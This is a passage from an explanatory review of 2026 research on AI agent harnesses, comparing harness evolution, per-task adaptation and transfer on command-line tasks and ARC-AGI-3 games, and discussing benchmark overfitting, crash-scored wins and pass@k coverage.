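| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

With 34 tasks and two runs, one success is worth about 1.5 points, so the two non-zero differences amount to roughly one attempt each.

The other experiment used all 89 tasks and gave every method five rounds. The first column below shows results when the agent had no access to the tests and had to judge its own work. The second shows results when the tests were available, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

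| Method | Without tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts, original harness | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the one before | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness adapted to each task separately | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the original harness solved about 68%. Harness evolution solved 79.0%, a gain of 11 points, but five attempts with the original harness gained 14. On a single attempt, the evolved harness solved 69.7%, about two points more than the original. That difference is within the noise, because the original harness's score with GPT-5.4 mini differed by 2.5 points between the two parts of the study (59.4% and 56.9%).

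The evolved harness showed little or no improvement on new tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that harness evolution overfits severely to its training tasks, but a simpler explanation is that the harness had learned very little. It gained only two points on the search tasks, so there was little improvement to carry over to others, and the study gives no scores for the 45 training tasks in the split experiment. Choosing a version using ten tasks would also have been close to random. If repeated attempts at a typical task have a variance of 0.1, the difference between the two averages in the first table has a standard error of about 3 points, so the test could have missed a real gain of five points.

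There is some evidence that harnesses can transfer. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a store of diagnosed successes and failures from its training tasks. When a new task arrives, it retrieves similar cases and adjusts the harness to suit, without any feedback on the new task. It scored 80.6% on Terminal-Bench, against 72.2% for the best fixed harness tested. The learned harness helped on some unfamiliar sets of tasks but not others, and it raised average success by 9.8 points across six other base models. The baselines included commercial products with their own design choices, so the lead on Terminal-Bench is not purely a result of learning from experience.

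### Adapting a harness during an ARC-AGI-3 game

Wang and colleagues got a very different result with games. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation wrote to test AI agents (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

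The score depends on how few actions the agent takes as well as on whether it completes each level. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap for very fast play. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so an agent that completes only the first level gets at most one fifteenth of the marks.

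Wang and colleagues started from VISTA, a harness designed for these games, with its memory switched off. They then let the agent change more and more of its own harness while it played. The agent could take up to 2,000 actions per game.

| What the agent could change during the game | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Notes, skills, tools and control code | 77.5 | 38.2 |

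With Claude Opus 4.8, full adaptation raised the score in 19 of the 25 games and lowered it in four. The average gain was 34 points, with a standard error of about 7 across games. The agents wrote tools that included a program that compares two frames and one that links the states of a game. In the game tr87, GPT-5.6 Terra went from 11.8 to a perfect score.

The gains were smaller in five longer games and simulators from EdgeBench, including a theme park and a dungeon. Each agent had 12 hours. Adaptation raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Adaptation improved results in seven of the ten combinations of game and model.

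### Adaptation and transfer

It may look odd that one study found no gain from changing a harness and then a very large one. But the two experiments estimate different quantities. Write R(h, g) for the average score of harness h in game or task g. A test of transfer measures

E[R(h*, g)],

where the experimenter fixes h* before the agent meets g. The 34 held-out command-line tasks were a test of this kind. A test of adaptation measures

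E[R(U(g), g)],

where U is a procedure that plays g for a while and writes a harness for it. A tool that decodes the symbols of one particular game adds to the second quantity and contributes nothing to the first. Wang and colleagues did not take the tools written for one game and try them in another, so the 77.5 carries no information about whether those tools would help there.

On the command-line tasks, adapting a harness to each task separately scored slightly below the best simple method, with and without tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the command-line tasks a model can solve, while specialised tools can help more in an unfamiliar game.

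Adaptation is the right measure if an agent will play one game for a long time and can practise. For example, a company that runs the same warehouse simulation every night doesn't need a harness that also plays chess. The score should then reflect how much practice the agent used, as it partly does in ARC-AGI-3, where every exploratory move counts. Transfer is the right measure if someone will copy the finished prompt or harness into a game where it gets no practice.

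A test of adaptation still needs held-out games, meaning games that weren't used to design the procedure U. If designers improve an adaptive harness by watching it play 25 games, the harness can overfit to those 25 even though it writes fresh notes in each. The public ARC-AGI-3 games came out before VISTA, so VISTA's designers could have used them this way. Any resulting overfitting would affect the 77.5 more than the gain, because the baseline also used VISTA.

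### Why the private games differ from the public ones

The ARC Prize Foundation divided its games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and closely guards another 55 for its competition.

The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them, whereas most test sets resemble the training data. The foundation chose this design because of its two earlier benchmarks, which used puzzles on coloured grids, with private puzzles similar to the public ones. It believes that models learned to solve the private puzzles by training on enormous numbers of puzzles of the same type, perhaps machine-generated. As evidence, it cites a reasoning record in which Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt included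 neither the numbering nor the benchmark's name. New puzzles from a generator are a weak test of how a model handles unfamiliar tasks if it has already trained on almost everything the generator can produce.

People can still finish the harder games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished it on first seeing it.

This design makes overfitting harder to measure. A lower score on the private games could come from overfitting to the public ones, from unfamiliar mechanics or from difficulty, and the foundation made sure that the last two are present. To separate these causes, an experimenter would also have to run the original harness on both sets, as in the poker table at the start.

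The foundation does not put public scores on its official leaderboard. On the semi-private games, the scores at release in March 2026 were 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these figures are not current. They are also not comparable with the 77.5, because the models had only a three-line prompt and no special harness.

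In an early trial, the foundation had researchers build harnesses while looking at only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then ran the harnesses on the whole public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% in bp35. Neither game was among the three, so taken at face value, the example shows a harness that transferred almost perfectly to one new game and failed completely in another. *ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless presents it as clear evidence that success on familiar games does not translate to unfamiliar ones.

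### What a near-perfect public score shows

By the summer of 2026, agents could finish the public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a coding agent, each of which started every game with an empty memory. The simplest kept a written description of how the game worked. The most elaborate also maintained a program that simulated the game and checked the program against every frame the agent had seen. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its two highest settings, the elaborate version completed every public level with an efficiency score of about 99%. At the highest setting, the simplest version also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

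This is strong adaptation, since the agent worked out each game from nothing within a single run. It is unclear whether it would do as well on other games. GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the games, so its training data may have included them, and Rodionov claims only that the public set is saturated. Checking the simulation against past frames has the same limit as replaying a deal, because the simulation can still be wrong about situations the agent has not reached.

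A perfect public score doesn't even require a model. The foundation released a program that gets 100% by repeating moves recorded from human players.

Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, reported that strategies without any intelligence could win all 25 public games. By Liew's account, ten could be won with a single blind move, and five with a single move made after checking what the moves do. Nine others required repeating one action up to 200 times, and the last required some varied trial and error.

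The claim is hard to accept as stated, because the foundation gives every game at least six levels, and one legitimate move cannot finish six levels. Liew also found that in 18 of the 25 games, a click without coordinates crashed the game and the program recorded the crash as a win. The log of one supposed one-move win contained an error immediately before the victory. A random player with 200 moves per game won no games, although it would almost certainly have made the winning move in most of those ten games. Many of the one-move wins were therefore probably crashes. Some of the others may have been wins of a first level, which the foundation says random play can occasionally achieve.

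The recorded human moves are still enough to show that public scores do not prove intelligent exploration. Mechanical methods also have some success on the hidden games. The top two entries in a 2025 preview of the competition used a small neural network and a map of visited states to search through possible moves. The winner scored 12.58% on three games its developers had not seen.

### Notes from old games, tried on new ones

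*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested whether an agent plays a new game better because of what it wrote down in earlier ones, which none of the results above shows. Lenton and colleagues wrote a generator for each public ARC-AGI-3 game that produces new versions of its first level with the same rules. One agent played eight levels from each of 15 games, in mixed order, and could keep notes and programs. They then froze its memory and tested it on new levels of those 15 games and on levels of ten games it had not played. A second agent did the same with its memory wiped before every level.

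With Kimi K3.1 Pro, the agent solved 65.8% of the levels in the first phase, as did the agent whose memory was wiped. Keeping notes reduced a combined measure of actions, failures and demonstrations by 3% on new levels of known games, which is within the noise. On new games the reduction was 10%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 18%, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The model without a harness solved only 25.8%. The harness therefore helped a great deal by changing how the model played, while the notes had no measurable benefit.

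A short set of human-written instructions did better than the notes. The instructions told the agent to ask for a demonstration of each new game, try every action the demonstration had left out, and record the controls and the winning condition. They also told it to simulate the game in code and use the simulation to plan. The share of levels solved rose to 77.5%. The agent did this well from its first visit to each game and did not improve on later visits, which suggests that the instructions worked as general advice on approaching a game. This was a single pilot run, and it did not test the agent on the ten other games or with its memory wiped.

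Lenton and colleagues ran most of their experiments on easier grid puzzles, where notes could help a lot on known tasks and still not transfer to new ones. GLM-5.3 Flash, instructed to save one checked program per puzzle type, cut its costs by 74% on new examples of familiar types but by only 7% on unfamiliar types, which was indistinguishable from zero. Changing a model's weights transferred better. When Lenton and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash, its costs fell by 57% on familiar types and 29% on unfamiliar ones. Part of that gain came from learning to operate the harness, which the untrained model did badly.

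Since the public games may have leaked into training data, Lenton and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 write 28 new games for a private set. Kimi K3.1 Pro at first solved 19% of the levels in the new games, against 28% in the public ones. Lenton and colleagues then simplified eight of the new games and chose 25 for the final set to match the public games. After these changes, Kimi solved 28% of the levels in both sets, GLM-5.3 Flash solved 43% of the new ones and 40% of the public ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved all of them. These similar scores are only weak evidence that familiarity doesn't matter, because the matching would have hidden the first gap whether it came from unfamiliarity or from harder puzzles.

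### Solving new problems or solving old ones more often

A higher score on new tasks can come about in two ways. The agent may succeed more often on tasks it could already solve now and then, or it may solve tasks that had always defeated it. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first elicitation and the second expansion. To tell them apart, they measured the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts, known as pass@k. If an agent has made n attempts at a task and c succeeded, the estimate for that task is

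1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average over all tasks is the agent's coverage.

Consider ten puzzle games and three prompts.

| Prompt | Games it can win | Chance of winning one of these per attempt | Success on one attempt | Games won at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 20% | 10% | 5 |
| Optimised, first version | The same 5 | 80% | 40% | 5 |
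| Optimised, second version | All 10 | 20% | 20% | 10 |

An optimiser that selects by average score will keep the first version, although only the second has learned to win anything new. For an agent that gets one attempt per game, that is the right choice. If the aim is to collect winning games to learn from, the second version is worth more. (Coverage is useful for puzzles but not for poker, where even a bad player will win most deals at least once in 64 tries.)

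Kim and colleagues optimised harnesses with Meta-Harness, mostly outside games. In LawBench, a model reads a description of a case and predicts the criminal charges. On 100 test cases, the optimised harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt success rate by 25 points, putting it 16 points above the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with the original harness. With 64 attempts per case, the small model solved 56 cases with the optimised harness and 53 with the original, while the large model solved 60. The small model solved seven cases only with the optimised harness and four only with the original, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 49 cases it solved with both harnesses accounted for 21 of the 25 points gained on a single attempt.

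Expansion was easier to find where the agent's actions determined what it saw next, as they do in a game. One question, from a set that requires two searches of Wikipedia, was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. With the original harness, the agent repeated the question in its second search and never found the page it needed in 128 attempts. With the optimised harness, it searched for the name its first search had returned and answered correctly 122 times. On the hardest tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of phone apps, coverage over 128 attempts rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. On the hard Wikipedia questions, it rose by at most one question. When Kim and colleagues repeated the optimisation with more hard questions in the training mix, success on one attempt improved but coverage did not.

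The harness optimised on LawBench and two other datasets was also tested on three new classification tasks, with labelled examples from each. With one attempt, it did slightly better than the original harness on two of the tasks. With 64 attempts, it solved a smaller share of cases on all three, by 6, 8 and 11 percentage points.

One reason was the way the optimised harness's code chose a prompt. It counted the possible labels and measured their average length, and when there were many short labels it allowed several answers. That suited criminal cases, which can involve more than one charge. But one of the new tasks was to sort messages from bank customers, where exactly one label is correct. When a customer wrote, "I need a new card and I live in the United States," the agent gave two labels, one for ordering a card and one for support by country. The second was correct, but the answer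 was marked wrong because it included both.
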